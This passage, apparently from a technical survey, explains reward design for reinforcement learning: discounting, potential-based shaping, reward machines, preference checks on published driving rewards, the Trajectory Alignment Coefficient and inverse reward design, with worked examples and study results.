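Knox recommends defining an *episodic* task, meaning one that ends, without discounting. The return is then easier to read, since −240 means that the agent took 240 steps. He also argues that people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting, so discounting makes the reward function match their preferences less well. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is a suitable model of human preferences.

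Without discounting, though, the designer has to put any reason to hurry into the reward. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, an agent that takes ten steps and one that takes ten thousand get the same return. A small penalty per step fixes this, and the designer can set its size by asking how much a minute's delay matters.

Tasks that never end usually need discounting, because otherwise the return can be infinite. But a neural network may be unable to represent the policy that is best in every state. Knox shows, with an argument from Naik and colleagues (2019), that with discounting, the best policy the network can represent can then depend on where the agent starts. The start should hardly matter in a task that goes on forever. Marklund and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average reward per step, as the estimate for participant 25 does.

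Fixing the problem's discount factor separately from the algorithm's gives the designer a stable way to score the trained agent. If the score is poor, the designer can see that the algorithm's setting caused it. The agent can still learn the wrong behaviour, because an algorithm with γ = 0.5 looks for the policy that is best at γ = 0.5.

Training code can also blur the definition of the task, because it often stops an episode after a fixed time merely for convenience. At a true ending, such as a crash, no more reward can follow, so the final state has a value of zero. At a cut-off, the task would have continued, so Knox says the algorithm should add the discounted estimated value of the last state.

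### Keeping shaping rewards separate

Knox generally advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them, which implies avoiding reward shaping. Standard textbooks give the same advice, though Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto break the rule in their textbook by adding a bonus to one agent's reward to encourage exploration.

If an agent can't learn without shaping rewards, Knox recommends writing the task's reward function first and putting the shaping rewards in a second function. The agent trains on the sum of the two, and the designer can plot the task return and the shaped return separately during training. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the agent is collecting the extra rewards at the expense of the task, which the designer would miss with a single combined function because the only curve would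 be rising.

One kind of shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, that says roughly how promising the state is. For a step from state *s* to state *s*′, the extra reward is

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over a trajectory, these extra rewards almost entirely cancel. The first two steps contribute

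[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀),

because γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After *T* steps, all that remains is γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every complete trajectory from that state gains or loses the same amount, so their order can't change.

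In the gridworld from the first section, let γ = 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The agent then gains 1 for each step towards the goal and loses 1 for each step away. The three trajectories that started four steps from the goal have the following returns.

| Trajectory | Task return (−1 per step) | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 4 steps | −4 | 4 | 0 |
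| Wanders, reaches the goal in 10 steps | −10 | 4 | −6 |
| Paces to and fro for 100 steps, never arrives | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The direct route still earns a return 6 points higher than the wandering one. The faulty reward in the first section also gave +1 for each step towards the goal, but it subtracted nothing for a step back, so pacing back and forth increased the return. The same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe also made the sidewalk term in the CARLA reward useless as a penalty.

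Potential-based shaping assumes that the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and that the task is "proper", meaning roughly that it is sure to end. Knox warns that people often overlook these assumptions. The potential must also be 0 at every ending, including bad ones. If a designer uses minus the remaining distance as the potential and forgets to set it to 0 after a crash, a car that crashes halfway keeps the credit for half the journey, while a parked car gets none.

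The formula must also use the algorithm's discount factor. Suppose the designer leaves γ out and rewards Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), but the algorithm discounts by 0.99. The terms then no longer cancel completely, and the agent gains about 1% of a state's potential for every step it spends there. If the potentials are large and positive, this can make the agent stay near the goal without finishing.

Shaping of this kind can't repair a bad task reward, because it doesn't change how policies rank. It also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple algorithms such as Q-learning, it has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the agent's initial Q-values for that state, so a misleading potential is equivalent to starting with bad value estimates. Knox lists other safe methods, such as gradually reducing the shaping rewards during training, and notes that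 researchers still disagree about whether shaping is desirable even when it is safe.

Designers rarely take these precautions. In the survey of autonomous-driving research by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 13 of 19 papers used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or keeping further from other vehicles. The researchers examined eight of these papers closely. None separated the shaping rewards from the task reward, used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged that they used shaping. Three measured performance by return, so the shaping rewards counted towards their reported results. Shaping is also common outside driving. Of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 15 said they had shaped their latest reward.

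### The case for more informative rewards

A reward that specifies the task correctly is of little use if the agent never learns from it. Rati Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), and the papers it is based on start from this problem and treat reward design as the work of a teacher who already knows how the agent should behave and wants it to learn quickly.

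In the gridworld, a reward of −1 per step makes all four moves look the same if the agent considers only the next reward. From four steps away, it has to look four steps ahead to see that one route is better. With the shaping rewards added, a step towards the goal gives 0 and a step away gives −2, so the agent can identify the better move from the next reward alone. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues used this idea to measure how informative a reward function is in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Their measure scores a reward function by how clearly it separates good actions from bad ones when the agent looks ahead by different numbers of steps.

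The most informative rewards tend to give a different number in almost every state, which makes them hard for a person to read or check. Devidze and colleagues therefore limit how many states can have a nonzero reward. Their method searches within that limit for the most informative reward function whose best policy is one the teacher accepts. A later paper from the same group, *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), updates the reward during training to suit what the agent has learnt so far. Both papers report good results on two navigation tasks.

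This approach answers Knox's main objection to shaping, since it checks that the extra rewards don't change the intended behaviour. But the teacher must be able to say which policies are acceptable, and designers often use RL because they don't know the best policy. In experiments by Booth and colleagues, rewards that worked well with one algorithm often worked badly with another, so a reward that is informative for one learner may not be informative for another. An informative reward therefore makes more sense as the second, separate function than as the definition of the task.

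### Tasks that a reward on states and actions cannot express

Everything so far has used a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that some tasks have no such reward. They consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but not all.

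For example, a robot travels through two corridors, one after the other, and meets a person in each. It may pass on the left both times or on the right both times, but it mustn't switch sides. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing on the left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second, with any discounting already included. The two acceptable policies have returns L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones have L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂. So whatever the four rewards are, if the acceptable policies tie for the highest return, the unacceptable ones must tie with them.

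The robot needs a record of what it did in the first corridor. Designers can add that record to the state by hand, as with the highest acceleration so far. A more systematic option is a *reward machine*, which Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a small diagram whose arrows show which events move the task from one stage to another and the reward for each move.

For the two corridors, the machine needs a starting stage and one stage for each side. Passing on the left in the first corridor leads to the "left" stage, and passing on the right leads to the "right" stage, with no reward for either. In the second corridor, the robot gets 1 if it passes on the side that matches its stage and 0 if it doesn't. The robot observes the current stage along with the ordinary state, so it can learn with standard algorithms. Similarly, in a delivery task, one stage lasts until the robot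 has picked up the parcel, and only in the next stage does it get a reward for reaching the address.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares reward machines with other ways of stating a task, including linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. It proves that reward machines and several of the alternatives can each express a task that the others can't.

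Booth and colleagues suggest that people might write correct rewards more often if they had this kind of structure. They also expect resistance, because the designer has to define the relevant events by hand, which many RL researchers dislike. They propose the idea for future work and don't test it. The structure probably wouldn't have helped participant 25, whose mistake was in the sizes of the numbers. The state in Hungry Thirsty already records hunger and thirst, so a Markov reward can express the task, and someone who draws a reward machine still has to choose a number for every arrow.

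## Checking a reward against preferences before training

A designer can test a reward function before training an agent on it. The simplest test is to choose two behaviours, one of which everyone agrees is better, calculate the return of each, and check that the better one has the higher return. Knox says that looking for mismatches between preference and return is the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

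### Comparing returns by hand

In a driving example from Knox's slides, the reward function gives a car +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. One car makes progress for four steps and crashes on the fifth, while another stays parked.

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives, then crashes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

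Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than have it certainly crash, but the crash has the higher return under this reward. Each number looks sensible on its own, and the fault appears only when they are added up, as with participant 25's reward for Hungry Thirsty.

Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 5 fixes this pair, since the drive now returns −1. But a car that makes progress for six steps and then crashes still gets +1, so the designer should repeat the comparison for the longest trip the car might make.

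Discounting can also undo the repair. Suppose the car makes progress for 100 steps before crashing, and the penalty is 150. Without discounting, the drive returns −50, which is correctly below the return for staying parked. At γ = 0.99, the progress adds 63.4 and the crash subtracts only 54.9, so the drive returns 8.5, which is more than staying parked returns. A designer whose algorithm discounts rewards should therefore compute returns with both the algorithm's discount factor and the task's.

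People find it hard to give trajectories consistent numerical scores, but Knox and colleagues point out that judging one better than another is sometimes easy. If a reward function gives the worse trajectory a higher return, even for a single pair, it has a fault, and a strong preference between the two suggests that the fault is serious. If the returns match the preference, the designer has learned only that the reward function ranks that pair correctly.

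The check is also useful after training, when an agent does something the designer dislikes. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the agent's trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the edited version has the higher return, the designer should look for another cause, such as poor learning.

### Seven of nine driving rewards

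Knox and colleagues applied the parked-car test to published rewards for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers, examined 10 of them closely and could estimate the returns for nine. They compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car.

The reward published with the CARLA simulator is one of the seven. It gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress along the shortest route and subtracts 0.00002 times the crash damage, which Knox and colleagues report ranges from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gains about 500 points for distance and loses at most 0.00002 for damage, equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The crash also ends the trip, so the car misses the remaining 500 points, but it still scores far higher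 than a parked car.

The researchers estimated these returns by assuming good driving up to the crash, choosing the best plausible values for terms that add reward, and using a one-kilometre route when they had too little information to estimate the length. These choices favour the crash over the parked car, but they matter little when the gap is as large as CARLA's. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the other nine papers, but from reading their rewards they expected a similar proportion to fail.

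Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end an episode, all of which a reader would need to repeat the test. The researchers got the missing details by writing to the authors.

Knox and colleagues also recommend checking the list of components for gaps and overlaps. If the reward leaves out passenger comfort, a jerky ride and an otherwise identical smooth one have the same return, so comparing them would reveal the gap. An overlap is harder to fix. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, but the first also covers injuries and the second also covers ordinary wear. The researchers suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other property, and repairs to the car, then removing the repairs part because the repair cost penalty already covers it.

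### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can put success, parking and crashing in the right order and still favour reckless driving. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

That is higher than the parked car's 0, though few people would get into a car with a one in ten chance of crashing.

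To find how much risk this reward allows, let *q* be the probability of a crash and look for the value at which driving and parking are equally good:

10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 0, so *q* = 10/60 = 1/6.

Driving has the higher expected return at any crash risk below one in six. Knox and colleagues call the point where the expected returns are equal an *indifference point* and state it as the probability of success, which is 5/6 here. One of the axioms in the first section guarantees that such a point exists.

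The designer can also start with an acceptable risk and work out the penalty. Writing G for the return of each outcome, the two formulas are

*q* = (G_success − G_parked) / (G_success − G_crash)

G_crash = G_success − (G_success − G_parked) / *q*.

If the designer will tolerate only one crash in 10,000 drives, the crash must return 10 − 10/0.0001 = −99,990, because one crash must cancel the gains from 9,999 successful drives. This is about 2,000 times the original penalty, and it's hard to imagine anyone arriving at it by asking how bad a crash feels compared with a successful trip.

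To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into kilometres per crash. At a crash risk of one in six, there are five successful drives for every crash, and the drive that crashes covers half the route. With 10 km trips, that makes 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per crash. At a risk of one in 10,000, it is about 100,000 km.

Of the nine driving rewards, only the two that passed the parked-car test have an indifference point. Even the stricter of the two allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. That estimate is rough, because the researchers got it by multiplying the crash risk for that age group by 37, but a 2,000-fold gap allows for a large error.

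The other reward that passed comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for crossing successfully. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and an episode ends after 20 seconds. Suppose crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps. A successful crossing then returns 0.8, a crash halfway across returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out returns −1. Crossing therefore has a higher expected return than waiting if the chance of a crash is below 1.8/10.9, or about one in six.

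Isele and colleagues used a longer time limit, 60 seconds, when something blocked the car's view. This lowers the return from waiting to −3 and raises the acceptable risk to 3.8/10.9, more than one in three. A car that maximises expected return would therefore take more risk where it can see less. A designer would be unlikely to notice this without calculating the indifference point.

A realistic crash penalty can make learning harder. With a penalty of 99,990, a beginner that crashes on one drive in 100 has an expected return of about −990, so it gets a higher return by staying parked and may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the reward should still reflect the risk people will tolerate. The designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or use a smaller crash penalty early in training and gradually raise it to the full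 value.

Another danger is *clipping*, in which training code limits every reward to a fixed range. Knox warns about this, using the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the code limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision's reward becomes −1. If staying parked earns 0, the reward then favors driving whenever the crash risk is below one in two. The designer should therefore calculate the indifference point from the rewards after any clipping.

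### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) in 2025 to help designers tell whether each change to a reward makes it better or worse. It gives a single score, which a list of reversals doesn't provide, by comparing a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking of the same trajectories by return. The score is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

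The formula counts pairs of trajectories:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number that tie under the reward but not for the person.
- Y₀ is the number that tie for the person but not under the reward.

This measure is Kendall's τ-b, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards. If outcomes depend on chance, the person can also rank gambles, and the calculation then uses expected returns.

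The driving example has four outcomes: success, parking, crashing and the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. They make six pairs.

| Pair | Person prefers | Expected returns | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, parked | Success | 10 and 0 | Yes |
| Success, gamble | Success | 10 and 4 | Yes |
| Success, crash | Success | 10 and −50 | Yes |
| Parked, gamble | Parked | 0 and 4 | No |
| Parked, crash | Parked | 0 and −50 | Yes |
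| Gamble, crash | Gamble | 4 and −50 | Yes |

With five agreements, one disagreement and no ties, the score is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + TAC)/2, or 5/6 here.

Ties lower the score less than reversals do. Suppose a reward gives points only for a safe landing, and an expert has picked the better landing in each of 15 pairs. In eight pairs, only the expert's choice lands safely. In the other seven, both landers crash and the returns tie. The score is 8 / √(15 × 8) = 0.73. If the reward had ranked those seven pairs in the wrong order, the score would have been 1/15, or 0.07.

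A perfect score shows only that the reward agrees with the comparisons used to calculate it. If the crash in the driving example returned −91, the gamble would have an expected return of −0.1, all six pairs would be in the right order and TAC would be 1. But the reward would still favor driving over parking at a crash risk of 9%. A designer who wants to rule out driving at a risk above one crash in 10,000 drives has to add a gamble with roughly that risk to the list.

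### Changes to the reward that leave TAC the same

Two rewards that rank every trajectory the same way should get the same score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that two common changes to a reward do not affect TAC, assuming the task never ends.

The first is to multiply every reward by the same positive number and add a constant. In tasks that can end, only the multiplication is always safe, for the reason given in the first section.

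The other change is potential-based shaping, whose extra rewards almost entirely cancel. TAC is certain to stay the same only if the two options in each pair have the same starting state, or the same probabilities of starting in each state. In the gridworld with −1 per step, for example, a direct route from four steps away returns −4, and one from ten steps away returns −10. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, shaping adds 4 to the first and 10 to the second. Both now return 0, so a person's preference for the shorter trip no longer matches the returns. Designers who use shaping should compare trajectories that start in the same state.

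### Choosing the trajectories

The result depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. If none of them shows an agent staying at the water, a reward that encourages this can get a high score. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories with clearly different behaviour. For Hungry Thirsty, they ran partly trained agents, grouped the resulting trajectories by the number of steps on which the agent was fed (under 30, 30 to 60, and 60 or more), and picked four at random from each group.

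This method involves some training, but the designer can reuse the same trajectories for every version of the reward instead of training a new agent each time. Human demonstrations would also work, and for simple tasks the designer can just imagine outcomes, as in the driving example.

The researchers tested whether 12 trajectories are enough by scoring 54 rewards with small samples and with a set of 1,200. They used the task metric in place of a person's preferences and repeated the test 50 times for each sample size.

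| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, so a value of 0.83 means that, leaving ties aside, about 91% of pairs of rewards are in the same order under the small sample as under the large one. This is enough to separate very different rewards, but a small difference in score is weak evidence. A larger task may need more than 12 trajectories, and ranking them takes more work because a full ranking has to order 66 pairs for 12 trajectories and 300 for 25.

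### Measures that need a known reward

EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021), DARD (Wulfe et al., 2022) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2024) measure the distance between two reward functions. Like TAC, they don't require training an agent on each reward. But to use them to judge whether a reward is correct, the designer needs another reward already known to be correct, which someone who has only an idea of good behaviour doesn't have.

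These distances are more useful when a trusted reward exists and the designer wants to check that a modified version still agrees with it. TAC can also make this check, using the trusted reward's ranking instead of a person's. Judging a new reward with TAC, however, requires a person to supply preferences, and the score will be misleading if those preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

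### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC in 2025 with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Each participant made four such choices under each of three conditions. In one, they saw only the rewards, and an earlier section described how they did. In another, they also saw each reward's TAC score. In the third, they saw the scores and a chart comparing the expert's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return.

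To decide which choices were correct, the researchers trained agents on every reward with three simple algorithms and a range of settings. The correct reward was the one whose agents were fed for more steps, both at the end of training and over training as a whole.

| | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
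| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not after the researchers corrected for running several tests. The times also exclude the time spent ranking the trajectories.

Eight of the 11 participants liked the version with the chart best. One said the chart showed exactly which trajectories were out of order. Two liked the score without the chart least, because a single number gave them too little information. Three participants chose correctly every time without any help.

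The gain in accuracy is large, but the test favoured TAC because the task metric stood in for the domain expert. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of fed steps, then used fed steps again to decide which reward was better. A real expert would be less consistent and might care about things the metric leaves out.

The differences between the rewards were also large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two of 200 steps on average, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. Participants could simply pick the higher score and be right, without understanding either reward. Ten of the 11 said that TAC, with or without the chart, had helped them understand the rewards best, but the study didn't test their understanding.

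### Tuning the weights for Lunar Lander

In the Lunar Lander study described earlier, Muslimani and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder task of setting a reward's weights themselves. The craft starts near the top centre of the screen and must land between two flags. The agent controls the main and side engines. It observes eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the craft's angle, one for how fast it is turning, and one for each leg, showing whether it is touching the ground. An episode ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

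The reward is a weighted sum of eight components.

| Component | Value at each step | Sign of a sensible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Change in distance from the pad | Negative |
| Speed | Change in speed | Negative |
| Tilt | Change in angle from upright | Negative |
| Leg contact | Change in the number of legs on the ground | Positive |
| Side engine | 1 if in use, otherwise 0 | Negative |
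| Main engine | 1 if in use, otherwise 0 | Negative |
| Crash | 1 on crashing, otherwise 0 | Negative |
| Safe landing | 1 on landing safely, otherwise 0 | Positive |

The first four components measure changes, so without discounting, their totals depend only on the starting and final values of the quantities measured, as with CARLA's sidewalk term. The totals for the engine components grow with each step the engines are used.

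One researcher acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any scores. The participants worked from 15 of these pairs, chosen at random. Six of the 11 participants saw an agreement score, TAC, alongside the returns. The researchers then trained five agents on each final reward and ran 125 test landings, counting a landing as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

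The participants who saw TAC succeeded more often (63% vs. 20%), made slightly fewer adjustments (44 vs. 50 on average), and reported about 30% less mental workload. The table lists all 11 participants by final TAC score.

| Final TAC | Saw TAC? | Adjustments | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 89 | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 80 | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 19 | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 55 | 17% |
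| 0.68 | No | 8 | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 86 | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 5 | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 21 | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 16 | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 54 | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 79 | 0% |

No reward with a score below 0.62 produced a successful landing. Above that, success ranged from 0% to 100%, so low scores predicted failure more reliably than high scores predicted success. One reason is that TAC measures how well a reward matches the expert's preferences, not how easily an agent can learn from it. The participant who scored 0.73 gave a weight of 1,000 to safe landing and 0 to everything else. An agent trained on that reward gets nothing until it happens to land safely, and only 17% of its test landings succeeded. Another reason is that some of the expert's preferences had little to do with reaching the pad. For instance, the expert preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first.

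The difference between the groups may be due to chance. The reported *p*-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test on the same results gives about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The TAC group also rated themselves as slightly more experienced in reward design (5.8 out of 7, versus 5.0). That difference wasn't significant, but a real one could easily go undetected among 11 participants.

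The comparison is still informative because both groups saw the returns and the expert's choices, so participants without TAC could have counted the agreements themselves. If the benefit is real, it comes largely from having a program do the counting after every change.

The score doesn't show which component is at fault. The participant who finished with a low score of 0.42 had given positive weights to distance and speed, which reward the craft for moving away from the pad and speeding up. The participant stopped after 16 adjustments without correcting either sign. A participant without TAC made the same mistake, and another gave crashing a weight of +20. Muslimani and colleagues list finding the misaligned components as future work.

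Neither study measured how long it takes to collect the preferences. In the first, the researchers generated them automatically, and in the second, an expert watched 148 pairs of clips. TAC saves time only if collecting the preferences takes less time than the training runs it replaces. That seems likely for a simulation where training takes days, but less so for Hungry Thirsty, where it takes a few minutes.

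### Letting a program set the weights

Even with TAC, participants needed dozens of adjustments, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed Soft-TAC, which a program can use to find the weights. Ordinary TAC stays the same under small changes to the weights and then jumps when a pair changes order, which gives a learning algorithm little to follow. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth average over all pairs:

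average of *y* × tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

Here *y* is 1 if the person prefers trajectory τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, the average approaches ordinary TAC for pairs without ties. Because tanh levels off, a pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order by a large margin has little effect on the weights, which helps when the person has mislabelled some pairs.

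Agents trained with the weights Soft-TAC found from all 148 of the expert's judgements for Lunar Lander landed on the pad 70% of the time. A standard method of learning from preferences reached 50%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants who used TAC had reached 63% with 15 of the judgements. Lunar Lander's built-in reward, whose weights vary widely between components, reached 100%.

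## Designing a reward that holds in more than one environment

A reward function can produce the right behaviour wherever the designer tests it and still have the wrong weights, because each test checks only the trade-offs that come up in that environment. In Hungry Thirsty, 83% of the reward functions were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the same reward functions were valid when the food and water were in opposite corners.

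Suppose a robot has to cross a park to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for each cell of dirt it crosses and *g* points for each cell of grass, and the designer has to choose *g*. On the designer's map, the robot can cross 6 dirt cells or 4 grass cells. The designer wants it to stay on the dirt, which it will do for any *g* above 1.5. The designer picks 8, sees the robot take the dirt route and stops testing. On a second map, the dirt route is still 6 cells but the grass route is only 2, and the designer wants the robot to take the grass. That requires *g* below 3, so with *g* at 8 the robot stays on the dirt. A *g* of 2 would work on both maps, but on the first map it produces the same route as 8, so more testing there would not have exposed the mistake.

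Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed three aids for designing a reward that holds in more than one environment. All three treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer intended, which may differ from the written one.

### Inferring the intended reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. A program can then work backwards. It computes how the robot would behave in that environment under the written reward, and asks which intended rewards would make that behaviour a good result. In symbols,

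P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*).

- *w̃* is the written set of weights, *M̃* is the environment it was written for, and *w* is a candidate for the intended weights.
- φ̃ lists the expected total of each *feature*, meaning each quantity that a weight multiplies, such as the number of grass cells crossed. The product *w*·φ̃ is therefore the expected return of the robot's behaviour under the candidate.
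- β states how reliable the designer is.
- Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate gains nothing by giving all behaviour a high return.
- P(*w*) is the candidate's probability beforehand.

In the park, the designer wrote 8 and the robot took the dirt route. The table shows three candidates that start out equally likely, assuming that β is 1 and that half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to each route.

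| Intended cost of grass | Return, dirt route | Return, grass route | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | 6% |
| 2 | −6 | −8 | 44% |
| 8 | −6 | −32 | 50% |

The written value comes out barely ahead of 2, because the dirt route is right under both.

Suppose some parks contain lava, which the designer never thought about, so its weight in the written reward is 0. Neither route on the designer's map crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect either route's return, and the inference leaves every possible value as probable as before. Suppose those values are −10, 0 and 10, all equally likely. On a new map, the robot can cross 6 cells of dirt or 3 of lava. If it follows the written reward literally, it crosses the lava for a return of 0 instead of −6. Averaging over the candidate values doesn't help, because their average is also 0.

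Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get this protection by having the robot choose the route with the best worst case among the candidates. Lava could return −30, while dirt returns −6, so the robot stays on the dirt. They acknowledge that the same caution would keep it away from an unfamiliar cell that held a pot of gold.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all the values of a feature doesn't affect ordinary planning, but in worst-case planning it can make an option look safe under every candidate reward only because its features are all zero. Of the three reference points tested, average behaviour in the design environment worked best.

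The experiments used gridworlds called Lavaland, with no lava on the training map and 5% lava on the test maps. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. A harder version had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The written reward was a formula fitted to those measurements on familiar terrain. Many other formulas would have produced the same behaviour in training while penalising lava, so the cautious robot still avoided it.

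Designers need to do little beyond recording the environments they had in mind, but the program needs more information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the inference treats the set of rewards the designer chose from, and the behaviour each would produce, as known. The method also assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tested it, and some of the Hungry Thirsty experts didn't manage this even in the easier layout. No human designers took part in the Lavaland experiments. The researchers picked the rewards themselves or drew them at random.

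### Writing one reward per environment

Designers with several environments in mind usually look for one set of weights that works in all of them, but fixing the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) instead let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines them.

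In the park, the designer could write 8 for the first map and 1 for the second, and each would be right where it was written. Averaging the two gives 4.5, which fails on the second map because 2 cells of grass then cost 9, against 6 for the dirt. The program instead multiplies the evidence from each environment:

P(*w* | all written rewards) ∝ P(*w*) × P(*w̃*₁ | *w*, *M̃*₁) × … × P(*w̃*ₙ | *w*, *M̃*ₙ).

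With the same three candidates and assumptions as before, 8 has almost no probability once the second map is included. The probability of 2 rises to 87%, and that of 1 is 13%. The robot plans with the weighted average, about 1.87, which works on both maps because it lies between 1.5 and 3.

Ratner and colleagues compared this with ordinary joint design in two user studies, recruiting participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every participant used both methods.

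- **Grid navigation, 30 people.** Participants set the weights for different terrains with sliders, for five maps. They saw the maps one at a time under the new method and all together under joint design.
- **Robot arm, 60 people.** Participants set four weights for a simulated arm moving around a home. The features were its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table.

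The researchers measured quality by *regret* in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is how much return, under the true reward, the robot loses by following the designed reward. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret, and ratings for ease of use were 84.6% higher. All three differences were statistically significant in both studies.

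Part of that gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work. To check, the researchers also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. This lowered regret in the grid study, but the separately designed rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

In three further grid experiments, with 80 participants each, separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were easy under either method. With all five, designers had to balance all of them on every map even when they designed separately. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. The average gains across these experiments were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret.

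These results may not fully apply to experts. The participants saw the desired path and had to find weights that reproduced it, whereas a real designer must also decide what the path should be. The participants could also check a set of weights by having a planner compute the path. A designer who has to train an agent for each check would need separate training runs for every environment.

### Choosing which environment to test next

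Designers also have to decide which environments to consider, and the ones they overlook may be where the reward fails. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have a program propose them:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a starting environment.
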